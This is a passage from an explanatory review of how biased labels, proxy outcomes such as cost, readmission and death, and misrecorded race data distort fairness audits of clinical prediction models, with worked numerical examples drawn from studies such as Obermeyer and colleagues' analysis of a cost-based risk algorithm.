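Dropping untested patients removes the false negative labels, but it limits the cohort to patients whom doctors tested, who are not a random sample. Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests have long known this problem as partial verification bias. According to the scoping review *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, leaving out unverified patients makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

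*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an invented example of cancer screening. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. The other 400 have normal scans, but 40 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. The scan's estimated error rates depend heavily on how the auditor handles the 385 patients who had no biopsy.

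| Treatment of patients without a biopsy | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 91% | 42% |
| Count them as healthy | 91% | 11% |
| Assume they resemble biopsied patients with the same scan result | 57% | 9% |

Dropping the untested patients does not change the true positive rate, because only tested patients can have a positive label, whether the untested are dropped or counted as negative. But it makes the false positive rate much worse, because it removes most of the healthy people with normal scans.

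The last row shows a standard correction, which here depends on five patients, each representing ten. If biopsies had found three cancers among the normal scans instead of five, the corrected true positive rate would be 69%. As the paper's title indicates, such corrections are unreliable when there are few false negatives. Dividing the patients by race would leave even fewer in each group.

The correction also assumes that tested and untested patients with the same recorded data have the same risk. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, argue that they often do not, because doctors can see pain or a sickly appearance that nobody records. Their model includes an unrecorded factor that affects both disease and testing. They constrain its estimates with the known prevalence of the disease and with the assumption that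 certain features, such as height in cancer testing, affect who gets tested only through risk. In simulations, both constraints generally made the estimates more accurate.

Knowing the true prevalence would let an auditor correct the invented audit. If they knew that 20% of Group 2 had the disease but observed it in only 10%, they could infer that doctors had tested half of the cases, and could double the apparent positive predictive value to 67%. But this requires a prevalence figure for each group from a source that does not depend on the same unequal testing, and such figures are much rarer than national ones.

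### Inferring labels for untested patients

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, keep the untested patients and estimate their labels. They use expectation-maximization, a general method that alternates between guessing missing values and refitting the model to the guesses. It works as follows:

1. Train a disease model $f$ on the tested patients only.
2. Train a second model to estimate each patient's probability of getting a test, $\hat{t}$, from their features and group. This model then stays fixed.
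3. Give every patient a working label $Q$. For tested patients it is the test result, and for untested patients it is the disease model's predicted risk.
4. Retrain the disease model on all patients to minimise the sum of $\mathcal{L}(Q, f) + Q\,\mathcal{L}(Y, f\hat{t}\,)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual penalty for a wrong probability.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions settle.

The second term in step 4 compares the observed label with the probability that the patient both has the disease and gets tested. For untested patients, this term lowers the predicted risk, and by more when a test was likely. For example, if an untested patient has a working label of 40%, one pass moves the predicted risk towards about 30% if the probability of a test was 90%, and towards 39% if it was 10%. The method thus treats an untested patient as more likely to be free of the disease if doctors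 would normally have tested them.

The method assumes that tests are accurate and that the recorded features include everything that affects both disease and testing. It gives no information about patients who have no chance of being tested. It also assumes that, among patients with the same recorded features, group membership can affect testing but not disease. This assumption rules out diseases whose symptoms differ between groups, which Chang and colleagues treated as a realistic case in 2022.

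Chang and Wiens measured fairness by the area between the two groups' ROC curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. In one simulated setting, doctors tested a quarter of all patients, and they tested one group twice as often as the other even though its disease rate was half as high.

| Training method | Median AUROC | Lowest AUROC across simulated diseases |
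|---|---|---|
| Count untested patients as healthy | 0.657 | Below 0.623 |
| Use tested patients only | 0.815 | 0.623 |
| Expectation-maximization | 0.787 | 0.768 |

Tested-only training was better on average but much less reliable. Among models with AUROCs between 0.825 and 0.875, the average area between the curves was 0.028 with expectation-maximization and 0.050 with tested-only training. Tested-only training was good enough when doctors tested most patients, but no method worked well when they tested very few.

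The researchers then took 5,301 White and Black patients from MIMIC-III, about 90% of whom had a blood culture, and treated their sepsis labels as correct. They hid some of the labels according to simulated testing habits. Expectation-maximization had the highest median AUROC of the methods compared, at 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on the full labels. Three of the eight alternatives had smaller gaps between groups than expectation-maximization, though one of them had an AUROC of only 0.342. The task is a weak test of any method because even the model trained on the full labels had a low AUROC.

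These methods help a developer more than an auditor, who needs correct labels to score a model against. Filling in the labels with another model brings its errors into the audit. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the measured gap in outcome rates between two groups equals

$$\text{true gap} + (u_2 e_2 - u_1 e_1)$$

where $u$ is the share of each group without a real label and $e$ is the average error of the imputed ones. Suppose doctors test 60% of Group 1 and 30% of Group 2, and the imputed labels understate risk by five points in both. The measured rate is then two points too low in Group 1 and 3.5 points too low in Group 2, although the imputation is equally accurate for each.

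Another approach uses the stage of disease at diagnosis. In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) assume that disease only progresses, from none to early to late, and that only tests reveal its stage. If one group is diagnosed later in the disease, doctors probably tested that group less. The method estimates how many patients would have been diagnosed if doctors had tested everyone as often as the best-monitored group.

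In their simulation, an ordinary model predicted too few cases in the undertested group, with 1.34 actual cases for each predicted one. The correction lowered the ratio to 1.02. In UK records on chronic kidney disease, patients with diabetes had ten times the odds of a urine test in any six months, and the correction lowered the ratio for patients without diabetes from 1.55 to 1.01. The kidney disease result is weaker evidence because nobody can observe who would have been diagnosed with more testing, so the "actual" cases come from the method's own reconstruction.

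### When everyone has the test

UK Biobank, a study of about 500,000 volunteers enrolled from 2006 to 2010, took blood from every participant whether or not a doctor saw a need. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, compared these results with the medical records of 186,449 participants. The records did not show the disease for 19% of people with blood values in the diabetes range, 32% of those in the chronic kidney disease range and 62% of those in the anaemia range. One abnormal sample is not a diagnosis, and doctors may reasonably leave a borderline value uncoded.

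A label built from diagnosis codes can miss patients whom doctors did test, so more testing would not have fixed all of this. Between 85% and 97% of the unrecorded participants later had the relevant test from their own doctor. Within a year of a first abnormal result, 81% of those with diabetes-range values had a diagnosis or prescription, compared with only 37% of those with values in the range for kidney disease and 38% for anaemia.

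For anaemia, the records were more complete for the groups that auditors usually expect to be undertested. Among participants in the disease range, doctors had already recorded anaemia for 57% of non-white and 36% of white participants, and for 45% of the most deprived fifth and 34% of the least deprived. By the formula for positive predictive value, a model that was right about 60% of the people it flagged in each ethnic group would appear to be right about only 34% of those flagged in the non-white group and 22% in the white group. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the model worked worse for white people.

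The choice of label can affect who is selected for diabetes testing. Jeong and colleagues trained one model on recorded diagnoses and another on the blood results, and used each to pick the 10% of people without a diagnosis who most needed a test. The first picked out 32% of the non-white participants with undiagnosed diabetes-range values, and the second picked out 89%. The second model selected 74% of all undiagnosed non-white participants, about 3% of whom had such a value. Part of the difference may be an artefact, because haemoglobin A1c can run higher in South Asian and Black people at the same blood sugar.

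When no such blood survey exists, researchers often check a model against later diagnoses. This worked fairly well for diabetes, because doctors eventually recorded nearly all cases. But of four anaemia models trained on different labels, the one that best predicted diagnoses over the next five years was the worst at identifying who had low haemoglobin at enrolment.

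## Cost, length of stay, readmission and death as proxy outcomes

Even outcomes that hospitals and insurers record almost perfectly can mislead an auditor, because they measure something other than illness. An insurer knows exactly what it paid for a patient's care, but the amount depends on how easily the patient could see a doctor as well as on how ill the patient was. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) calls this mismatch a "construct gap" and distinguishes it from human labelling bias, in which the people who assign the labels systematically disfavour a group. The two often occur together, as with readmission, which is not the same thing as illness and also depends on a doctor's decision to admit.

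### A model that used cost to find the sickest patients

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial model that health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which provides dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

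The researchers studied all primary care patients in risk-based insurance contracts at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, comparing 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. All had commercial insurance or Medicare. Once a year, the model scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims, which gave age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

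The hospital wanted to find patients with complex health needs, but the developers trained the model to predict total medical spending in the coming year. In the notation above, $Y^*$ is health need and $Y$ is cost.

### Little bias against cost, a large one against illness

Whether the model looks biased depends on which of the two outcomes an auditor uses. The table compares Black and White patients with the same score.

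| At the same score | Black patients | White patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost that year, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 | 3% |
| Cost that year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 | 4% |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 | 26% |

The model predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, so it passes a calibration audit against cost. But at the cut-off for automatic referral, Black patients were much sicker than White patients.

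Both results hold because spending differs between equally sick Black and White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer surgical admissions and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

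Average scores and costs would have hidden the problem even better, because they could make it look as if Black patients were favored. Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions, but their average score was only slightly higher (52nd percentile against 50th) and their costs were only 12% higher.

The count of chronic conditions comes from diagnosis codes and could carry its own bias, so the researchers also compared clinical measurements. At the same score, Black patients had systolic blood pressure 5.7 mmHg higher and haemoglobin A1c 0.6 points higher, along with worse kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. These values exist only for patients whom doctors tested, and part of the A1c gap may be an artefact, but every measure was worse for Black patients.

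To estimate how many Black patients the bias kept out, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is a generous estimate of what a better model could do, because the swap used the number of conditions each patient turned out to have that year, which no model could know in advance.

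### Three labels for the same patients

A second experiment gives a more realistic figure. The researchers trained three new models that differed only in their label on two thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. "Avoidable cost" means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays. The table gives the share of the whole population's costs and illness accounted for by the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

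| Model trained to predict | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Share of these patients who are Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first model and the last, even though each model did best on its own label and fairly well on the others. A developer who looked only at accuracy might therefore miss how much the choice of label mattered.

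Doctors did little to correct the original scores. Among the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. If it had chosen those with the worst predicted health, 29.2% would have been Black.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting an index that combined health and cost, with the same inputs and training method, reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

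Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, calls the use of cost "a flawed design choice". Obermeyer and colleagues are more forgiving, noting that the programme was partly meant to reduce costs and that the whole industry predicted cost. For a hospital that only wanted to forecast its spending, $Y$ and $Y^*$ would be the same and the model would have no label bias. Even the number of chronic conditions is only a proxy for who would benefit most from extra care, which is what the hospital needs to know. The hospital assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most, but someone whose many conditions are already under control may gain little.

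### Length of stay

A long hospital stay can reflect serious illness or a delay in finding somewhere for the patient to go. Suppose two patients are well enough to leave on day five. One goes home to a family who can help, while the other waits until day eight for a place in a nursing facility. Only the second patient has the outcome under a label such as "seven days or more", which Pfohl and colleagues used at Stanford.

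Insurance affects length of stay because it determines which facilities will accept a patient and how quickly. Traditional Medicare generally pays for skilled nursing care only after at least three days as an inpatient, which gives staff a reason to keep some patients longer. An uninsured patient may stay longer because no facility will take them, or leave early because of the bill. Death also shortens stays, so if patients who die remain in the cohort, someone who dies on day two counts as a short stay, along with the healthiest patients.

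Some groups need a place to go after discharge more often than others. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* (Ahmed, 2026) cites a systematic review of more than 5.5 million patients who had elective spine surgery. Black patients had 1.71 times the odds of White patients of a non-routine discharge, usually to somewhere other than home. If 10% of White patients needed such a discharge, that odds ratio would imply that 16% of Black patients did. If half of these patients in each group waited past day seven for a place, the wait alone would cause long stays for 5% of White patients and 8% of Black patients.

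Not all of that gap would be label error, since some patients need a rehabilitation facility because they are sicker. Similarly, Ahmed reports longer median stays after colorectal surgery among patients of low socioeconomic status, who also completed bowel preparation less often and had more complications.

Equal lengths of stay do not prove equal illness. In Obermeyer and colleagues' study, Black patients averaged 0.13 hospital admissions and 0.78 hospital days a year, and White patients averaged 0.09 and 0.50. That is about 6.0 and 5.6 days per admission, a difference that rounding could largely explain. Black patients in the study were considerably sicker overall, so the similar stays could mean similar illness on admission, or less hospital care for the same illness.

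### Readmission

A patient counts as readmitted only if they need to return, survive long enough to do so, go to a hospital in the data, and see a doctor there who decides to admit them. Most auditors want to measure only the need to return. The best-known problem is that the data miss returns to other hospitals. Deaths after discharge get less attention, although they remove from the readmission count some of the patients for whom discharge went worst.

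In the spine surgery review, Black patients had 1.33 times the odds of readmission within 90 days and 1.66 times the odds of death. If many of those deaths happened after discharge, the readmission figure understates how much more often Black patients became seriously ill again.

An auditor can count patients who die at home within 30 days of discharge in at least three ways. In the invented example below, each group has 1,000 discharges, and 17% of patients in each group return to the hospital or die, but more patients in Group 2 die before they can return. The model flags half of the patients who return, 80% of those who die and 19% of the rest.

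| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Readmitted (flagged) | 150 (75) | 120 (60) |
| Died without readmission (flagged) | 20 (16) | 50 (40) |
| Neither (flagged) | 830 (159) | 830 (159) |

| How the auditor treats the deaths | True positive rate, Groups 1 and 2 | False positive rate, Groups 1 and 2 | Positive predictive value, Groups 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as not readmitted | 50%, 50% | 21%, 23% | 30%, 23% |
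| Leave them out | 50%, 50% | 19%, 19% | 32%, 27% |
| Count death or readmission as the outcome | 54%, 59% | 19%, 19% | 36%, 39% |

The model is slightly better for Group 2 than for Group 1 when the label includes deaths. In the first row, it seems to raise too many false alarms in Group 2 because the label leaves deaths out, so 40 people who died are counted as false alarms.

Published audits do not always state how they handle deaths after discharge. *Auditing ICU Readmission Rates in an Clinical Database* (Raza, 2023) audits a readmission model on MIMIC-III by insurance, sex, ethnicity and language. The cohort reasonably excludes patients who died in hospital, since they could not be readmitted, but the paper does not mention deaths after discharge. The model missed 14% of readmitted patients with private insurance, 8% of those with Medicare and 6% of those with Medicaid. Its false positive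 rates for these groups were 25%, 37% and 19%, respectively.

Inconsistencies in the paper also make these results hard to rely on. Raza describes a dataset split evenly between readmitted and other patients, but the error rates and shares of patients flagged imply that only about 5% were readmitted. The text states that Black patients had a higher false positive rate than White patients, but the table gives 27% for Black patients and 35% for White patients.

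### Death in hospital

Death is the least ambiguous of these outcomes, but "death in hospital" also depends on where the patient dies. A patient who moves to a hospice and dies two days later counts as a survivor. So does one who dies after a transfer to another hospital, unless the auditor can link the two records.

Decisions to limit treatment also change the label. In the Boston data, staff had moved a larger share of dying White patients than of dying Black patients to comfort care only. If some of these patients had gone to a hospice instead, the hospital would have recorded fewer deaths, and the drop would perhaps have been larger among White patients. Putting a patient on a ventilator or dialysis can increase recorded hospital deaths, because a patient who cannot leave intensive care will probably die there.

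Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, and 100 patients in each group die within 30 days of admission. In Group 1, 60 die in hospital and 40 in a hospice. In Group 2, 80 die in hospital and 20 in a hospice. If an audit counted only deaths in hospital, a model that correctly predicts an average 30-day risk of 10% in each group would seem to overstate the risk by four percentage points in Group 1 and two in Group 2.

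The error can also hide a gap between groups. Decline is easier to foresee in patients who die in a hospice, so a model might flag 80% of them but only 50% of those who die in hospital. If it does so in both groups, its true positive rate for death in hospital is 50% in each. For death within 30 days, the rate is 62% in Group 1 and 56% in Group 2, because a larger share of Group 1's deaths occur in a hospice.

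Counting all deaths within 30 days of admission removes the effect of transfers and hospice, but it requires linking patient records to a death registry, which may work less well for some groups. Intensive treatment can also postpone a death until after day 30.

Even a complete record of deaths would not explain why one group dies more often. Ahmed attributes gaps in surgical outcomes to unequal care and social conditions, not to any algorithm. A model that predicts a higher risk of death for Black patients may therefore be accurate in the present health system but overstate the surgical risk they would face with equal care. Obermeyer and colleagues note a similar problem in hospital ratings, where using death and readmission rates penalises hospitals that serve poor or non-White patients.

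### When treatment changes the outcome

Doctors try to prevent every outcome in this section, and when they succeed, the outcome does not appear in the data. This affects an audit most when the model itself triggers the treatment. At Duke, patients with a red score receive extra care. If that care works, some patients whom the model correctly flagged will not return to the hospital, and an auditor will count them as false positives.

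In a hypothetical example, a model flags 100 patients in each of two groups, and 40 of the 100 in each group would return to hospital without extra care. Another 40 patients in each group, whom the model did not flag, also return. The extra care halves a patient's risk of returning, but staff reach all 100 flagged patients in Group 1 and only 30 in Group 2.

| | Either group, no extra care | Group 1 | Group 2 |
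|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who return | 40 | 20 | 34 |
| Unflagged patients who return | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 40% | 20% | 34% |
| Apparent true positive rate | 50% | 33% | 46% |

The groups were equally ill and the model worked equally well for both, but the hospital neglected Group 2. The auditor would wrongly conclude that Group 2 is sicker and that the model works worse for Group 1.

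*Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a framework for judging proxy labels, lists such intervention effects among the main difficulties in building models that support decisions. The programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have improved the health of the patients with the highest scores, so they ran several tests to rule out a large effect before using health to judge the model. Only 1.3% of the observations in their sample were of enrolled patients, which also limits how much the programme could have changed the results.

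An auditor can avoid the model's effect on outcomes by using records from before the hospital introduced it. But the outcomes in those records still depend on treatment, and doctors were already treating some patients earlier or better than others.

### A causal account of label bias

In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) examine when an audit against a proxy gives the right answer about the intended outcome. They focus on sufficiency (equal outcome rates across groups at the same score). They use causal graphs to distinguish proxies that result from the intended outcome, such as cost for illness, from proxies that lead to it, such as high blood pressure for stroke.

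A proxy that results from the intended outcome is unbiased if group has no further connection with it once the intended outcome is known:

$$Y \perp A \mid Y^*$$

When the intended outcome $Y^*$ leads to the proxy $Y$, the proxy should be independent of the sensitive attribute $A$ among patients with the same intended outcome, $Y \perp A \mid Y^*$. Cost fails this test as a proxy for illness because equally sick Black and White patients have different costs. When the proxy leads to the intended outcome, the condition is reversed, $Y^* \perp A \mid Y$. Blood pressure would fail as a proxy for stroke if one group had more strokes at the same blood pressure.

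For yes-or-no outcomes, a little algebra shows why the condition matters. Let $\beta_a$ be the share of people in group $a$ with the intended outcome who also have the proxy, and $\alpha_a$ the share of people without the intended outcome who have the proxy. If these shares do not vary with the score, then

$$P(Y=1 \mid f, a) = \alpha_a + (\beta_a - \alpha_a)\,P(Y^*=1 \mid f, a)$$

Let $\alpha$ be the proportion of patients without the true outcome who have the proxy outcome, and $\beta$ the proportion among patients with the true outcome. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in both groups, the gap measured with the proxy is the true gap multiplied by $\beta - \alpha$, so the proxy makes a real gap look smaller but doesn't create a false one. When $\alpha$ or $\beta$ differs between groups, the proxy can hide a gap completely. Suppose $\alpha$ is 5% in both groups, and $\beta$ is 90% in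 Group 1 and 60% in Group 2. If patients with the same score have true rates of 20% in Group 1 and 31% in Group 2, the proxy rate is about 22% in both groups.

Mhasawade and colleagues work out which conclusions follow for each kind of proxy. The conclusions marked "probably" need extra assumptions, mainly that the proxy carries enough information and that opposite effects do not cancel out.

| Proxy | If the audit shows a gap in the proxy | If it shows no gap |
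|---|---|---|
| Results from the intended outcome, unbiased | The intended outcome has a gap | The intended outcome probably has none |
| Leads to the intended outcome, unbiased | The intended outcome probably has a gap | The intended outcome has none |
| Biased, either direction | Little follows | The intended outcome probably has a gap |

The last cell is surprising because a clean audit against a biased proxy is a sign that the model is biased on the true outcome. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* similarly concludes that training a model to satisfy sufficiency on biased labels necessarily leaves it miscalibrated between groups on the true labels.

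Mhasawade and colleagues tested their account on the synthetic version of the cost data that Obermeyer and colleagues published, which covers 48,784 patient-years. They trained a model to predict spending without using race. At the 55th percentile, White patients had higher spending than Black patients with the same score, so the model failed even the cost audit. Adding race as an input made spending at that score equal. But the gap in chronic conditions grew wider, because the model now gave Black patients lower scores to match their lower spending.

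The method only works if the auditor already trusts at least one proxy. Mhasawade and colleagues treated the number of chronic conditions as unbiased, an assumption about diagnosis that the data cannot confirm. An auditor without a trusted proxy can still calculate how strong the bias would have to be to change the result. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) proves that many different hidden causes of a proxy's error lead to the same causal graph, provided that they do not affect group membership or feed directly into the prediction. This makes the analysis easier because the auditor does not have to list every cause.

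### When a proxy is good enough

Every outcome in a hospital database is a proxy to some degree, so errors alone are no reason to reject one. According to *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024), a linear regression on a proxy gives accurate results about the true outcome if the average error is unrelated to the inputs. For example, a cost label that was randomly too high for some patients and too low for others would do little harm, even if the errors were large.

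Few yes-or-no labels meet this condition exactly. If a hospital misses a random 20% of cases, the label understates risk by two percentage points for patients with a true risk of 10% and by 16 points for those with a true risk of 80%. However, the order of patients by risk stays correct, and because the misses do not depend on group, the comparison between groups remains fair in the sense of the causal account.

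A weaker condition is that the proxy's error is unrelated to group among patients with the same inputs. This prevents a model from scoring two otherwise identical patients differently because of race, but it does not protect a group whose inputs differ. Suppose every patient has a 20% chance of needing to return to hospital. When they do, those who live nearby return to the same hospital 90% of the time, and those who live far away 50% of the time. A model that uses distance to predict recorded readmissions will learn risks of 18% and 10%. With a threshold of 15%, it flags only the patients who live nearby. If 30% of Group 1 and 60% of Group 2 live far away, 70% of Group 1 and 40% of Group 2 get extra help, although everyone needs it equally. An audit against recorded readmissions would find the scores calibrated in both groups.

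Without distance as an input, the model would give everyone the same score, which is correct as a ranking of need. Using rearrest as a proxy for reoffending, *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) makes the general point that adding inputs can make a model worse at predicting the true outcome when the label is biased. But with two groups of equal size, the model without distance would score everyone at 14.4%, while recorded readmission rates would be 15.6% in Group 1 and 13.2% in Group 2. Despite being fairer, it would fail the audit that the model with distance passed.

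## How race and ethnicity get into the record

The invented audits in the last three sections assumed that every patient's group was recorded correctly. A hospital database usually gets a patient's race and ethnicity from a short exchange at a registration desk, and the entry passes through several computer systems before an auditor sees it. Any of these steps can make the recorded group $A$ differ from $A^*$, the group the patient would report.

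### Who asks and who answers

At the hospital in *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data*, a clerk asks for demographic details at registration and types the answers into the EHR. This works only if the clerk remembers to ask and is comfortable doing so, and the patient is willing and able to answer. In *Responses of Massachusetts hospitals to a state mandate*, executives from 17 hospitals reported that staff worried about upsetting patients. Some patients declined to answer, and others answered "American". According to one study in the review *Potential harms associated with routine collection of patient sociodemographic information*, patients lied about their race if they thought the answer would affect their treatment.

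Some clerks guess a patient's race or ethnicity. Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025), in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, describe clerks who judged by surname or appearance. Cowden, Drake and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, report that registration staff at their children's hospital in Kansas City sometimes assumed a patient's race or ethnicity to avoid an uncomfortable question. Databases rarely show which entries are guesses, so a paper that calls its race variable "self-reported" may be describing the hospital's policy rather than how staff recorded the data.

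Typing mistakes matter less. Staff at a large outpatient organisation in California correctly entered 92% to 97% of the answers that patients wrote down themselves, according to *Accuracy of data entry of patient race/ethnicity/ancestry and preferred spoken language*.

### The choices on the screen

A clerk can enter only the options that the software offers. Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, surveyed 4,333 parents at the three largest children's health systems in Michigan. Parents chose from the options in their health system's software, and the researchers compared the answers with the child's record. The share of exact matches on race ranged from 41% to 78%. It rose to between 79% and 88% when the researchers merged the options into five or six broad groups, so much of the mismatch was between options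 within the same broad group.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options for race | 17 | 6 | 49 |
| Match on race, after merging | 88% | 79% | 82% |
| No race recorded | 2% | 10% | 8% |
| Black children recorded as Black | 90% | 71% | 91% |
| Hispanic children recorded as Hispanic | 81% | 79% | 33% |

System B had the shortest list of options but the lowest match rate. This was partly because a tenth of its records had no race. Of the 77 Black children its staff had not recorded as Black, 38 were listed as "Other", 16 as White and one as American Indian or Pacific Islander, and 22 had no entry.

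Patients with more than one racial or ethnic identity are the hardest to record correctly. Cowden and colleagues asked the caregivers of 561 children to describe the child's race and ethnicity in their own words. According to the caregivers, 27% of the children had two or more identities, compared with 12% in the EHR. The EHR correctly identified only 35% of these children. Its "Ethnicity" field offered only a Hispanic option, and other backgrounds went in a separate field, confusingly named "Nationality", that staff could skip.

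Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information on population health*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They linked the EHRs of 5.86 million primary care patients to answers their households had given the US Census Bureau. About 125,000 patients had a single race in the EHR but were multiracial in the census data. Of these, 86% came from practices with more than 1,000 patients and no multiracial entries. Those practices probably had no way to enter more than one race.

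### Entries that change

A patient's recorded race can change from one visit to the next. In *Frequency of Discordant Documentation of Patient Race and Ethnicity*, Salhi, Macy and colleagues (2024) studied people with at least two emergency visits to the same Michigan hospital or health system within three years. The entries differed between visits for 1.7% of adults and 7.0% of children.

Patients sometimes change their own answer. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* (Hudson, van Staden and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys that asked the same American adults about their race several years apart. On average, about 4% of Black, 12% of Asian and 20% of Hispanic respondents gave a different answer.

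Software updates can also change the data. *Evaluating Demographic Data to Improve Confidence in Equity Analytics* (Straus, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes two such updates at Akron Children's Hospital in Ohio. In April 2020, the hospital matched its ethnicity field to the federal categories, keeping the entries "Hispanic" and "Non-Hispanic" and deleting all others. Families whose entries were deleted had to answer again. In June 2021, it removed "Hispanic" and "Other" from its list of races. An audit that spans these dates could show a change in the make-up of the groups even if the patients were the same. Other hospitals will face similar breaks in their data as they adopt the 2024 federal standard, which combines race and ethnicity in one question and adds a Middle Eastern or North African category.

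When a patient has several race or ethnicity entries, an auditor has to pick one. Straus and colleagues recommend the entry from the time of the visit. In an audit of a prediction model, that is the label the hospital had at the index time, but the latest entry is more often complete.

### From the hospital's system to a research database

Researchers rarely read the registration screen directly. At Akron, some of the reporting tools that analysts use showed only the first race listed on a patient's record. A patient registered as White and Black would appear as White in such a tool, or as Black if the clerk had entered the races in the other order.

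Race data can also be lost when it moves between systems. *Assessing disparities through missing race and ethnicity data* surveyed six centres that contribute to a registry of children with arthritis. Five entered their data by hand. The sixth sent it electronically and had the most missing race data, because nobody had connected the race fields in its EHR to those in the registry.

When researchers combine data from several hospitals, they must translate each hospital's labels into a common list. Tsalidis and colleagues describe a project on critically ill patients in which some hospitals had over 100 subcategories of ethnicity. Some hospitals had a "multiracial" option, while others let patients tick several boxes. *BOLD*, a dataset built from the MIMIC and eICU databases, reduces the original labels to eight categories, including "Unknown".

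The translation rules also determine which patients are counted as missing race. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, a study of primary care records, Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) treated race as missing if a record contained only "not Hispanic". Another team might reasonably have put those patients in "Other".

### Comparing the record with what patients report

The standard way to check recorded race is to ask patients and compare their answers with the record. Klinger and colleagues (2015), in *Accuracy of race, ethnicity, and language preference in an electronic health record*, did this for 569 smokers in a programme for minority and low-income patients at 13 primary care clinics. Of these patients, 27.0% reported that they were African American, but the EHR recorded only 20.4% as African American.

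Sensitivity and specificity measure such errors. Sensitivity is the share of a group's self-reported members whom the record places in that group. Specificity is the share of everyone else whom the record correctly leaves out. Hudson and colleagues quote both for the smokers, and Cowden and colleagues give both for the children in Kansas City.

| | Black: sensitivity, specificity | Hispanic: sensitivity, specificity |
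|---|---|---|
| Klinger and colleagues, adults | 70.9%, 98.8% | 83.8%, 99.8% |
| Cowden and colleagues, children | 91.0%, 98.2% | 91.8%, 97.0% |

Records in both studies left out members of a group more often than they wrongly added people to it. The low figure for Black adults may partly reflect mixed identities, since 41% of the African American participants also identified with another group. The study is more than ten years old and covers one kind of patient, so its figures are better for illustrating such errors than for correcting other datasets.

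Ouyang and colleagues found that 8.0% of patients with an entry in both the EHR and the census data had a different race or ethnicity in the two. The entries agreed most often for White, Black and Asian patients. The census data can also be wrong, because one person answers for the whole household. When Ouyang and colleagues compared the 2020 census with another Census Bureau survey from about the same time, 5.1% of people had different answers. Some patients' EHR entries would therefore differ from a later survey even if staff recorded every answer correctly at registration.

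### What misrecorded groups do to an error rate

Suppose that recording errors are unrelated to the model's flag among patients with the same true group and outcome. The true positive rate in a recorded group is then a weighted average of the true groups' rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) = \sum_g P(A^*=g \mid Y=1, A=a)\;\text{TPR}_g$$

Each weight is the share of the recorded group that really belongs to group $g$.

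Take 1,000 patients with the outcome, of whom 100 are Black. The model flags 60% of the Black patients and 80% of the others. With the sensitivity and specificity that Klinger and colleagues found for Black patients, the audit looks like this:

| | Recorded as Black | Recorded as another group |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 71 | 29 |
| Other patients | 11 | 889 |
| Total | 82 | 918 |
| Apparent true positive rate | 63% | 79% |

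The 20-point gap shrinks to about 17 points, mostly because the record wrongly lists 11 patients as Black, and they make up 13% of the recorded group. Even with a specificity of 98.8%, the 1.2% of patients who are not Black but are recorded as Black can be many people compared with a small group of Black patients. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients were Black, the recorded group would have about 14 Black patients and 12 others, and the gap would shrink to 11 points. With the figures for Hispanic patients and a group of 100, a 20-point gap would shrink only to 19.

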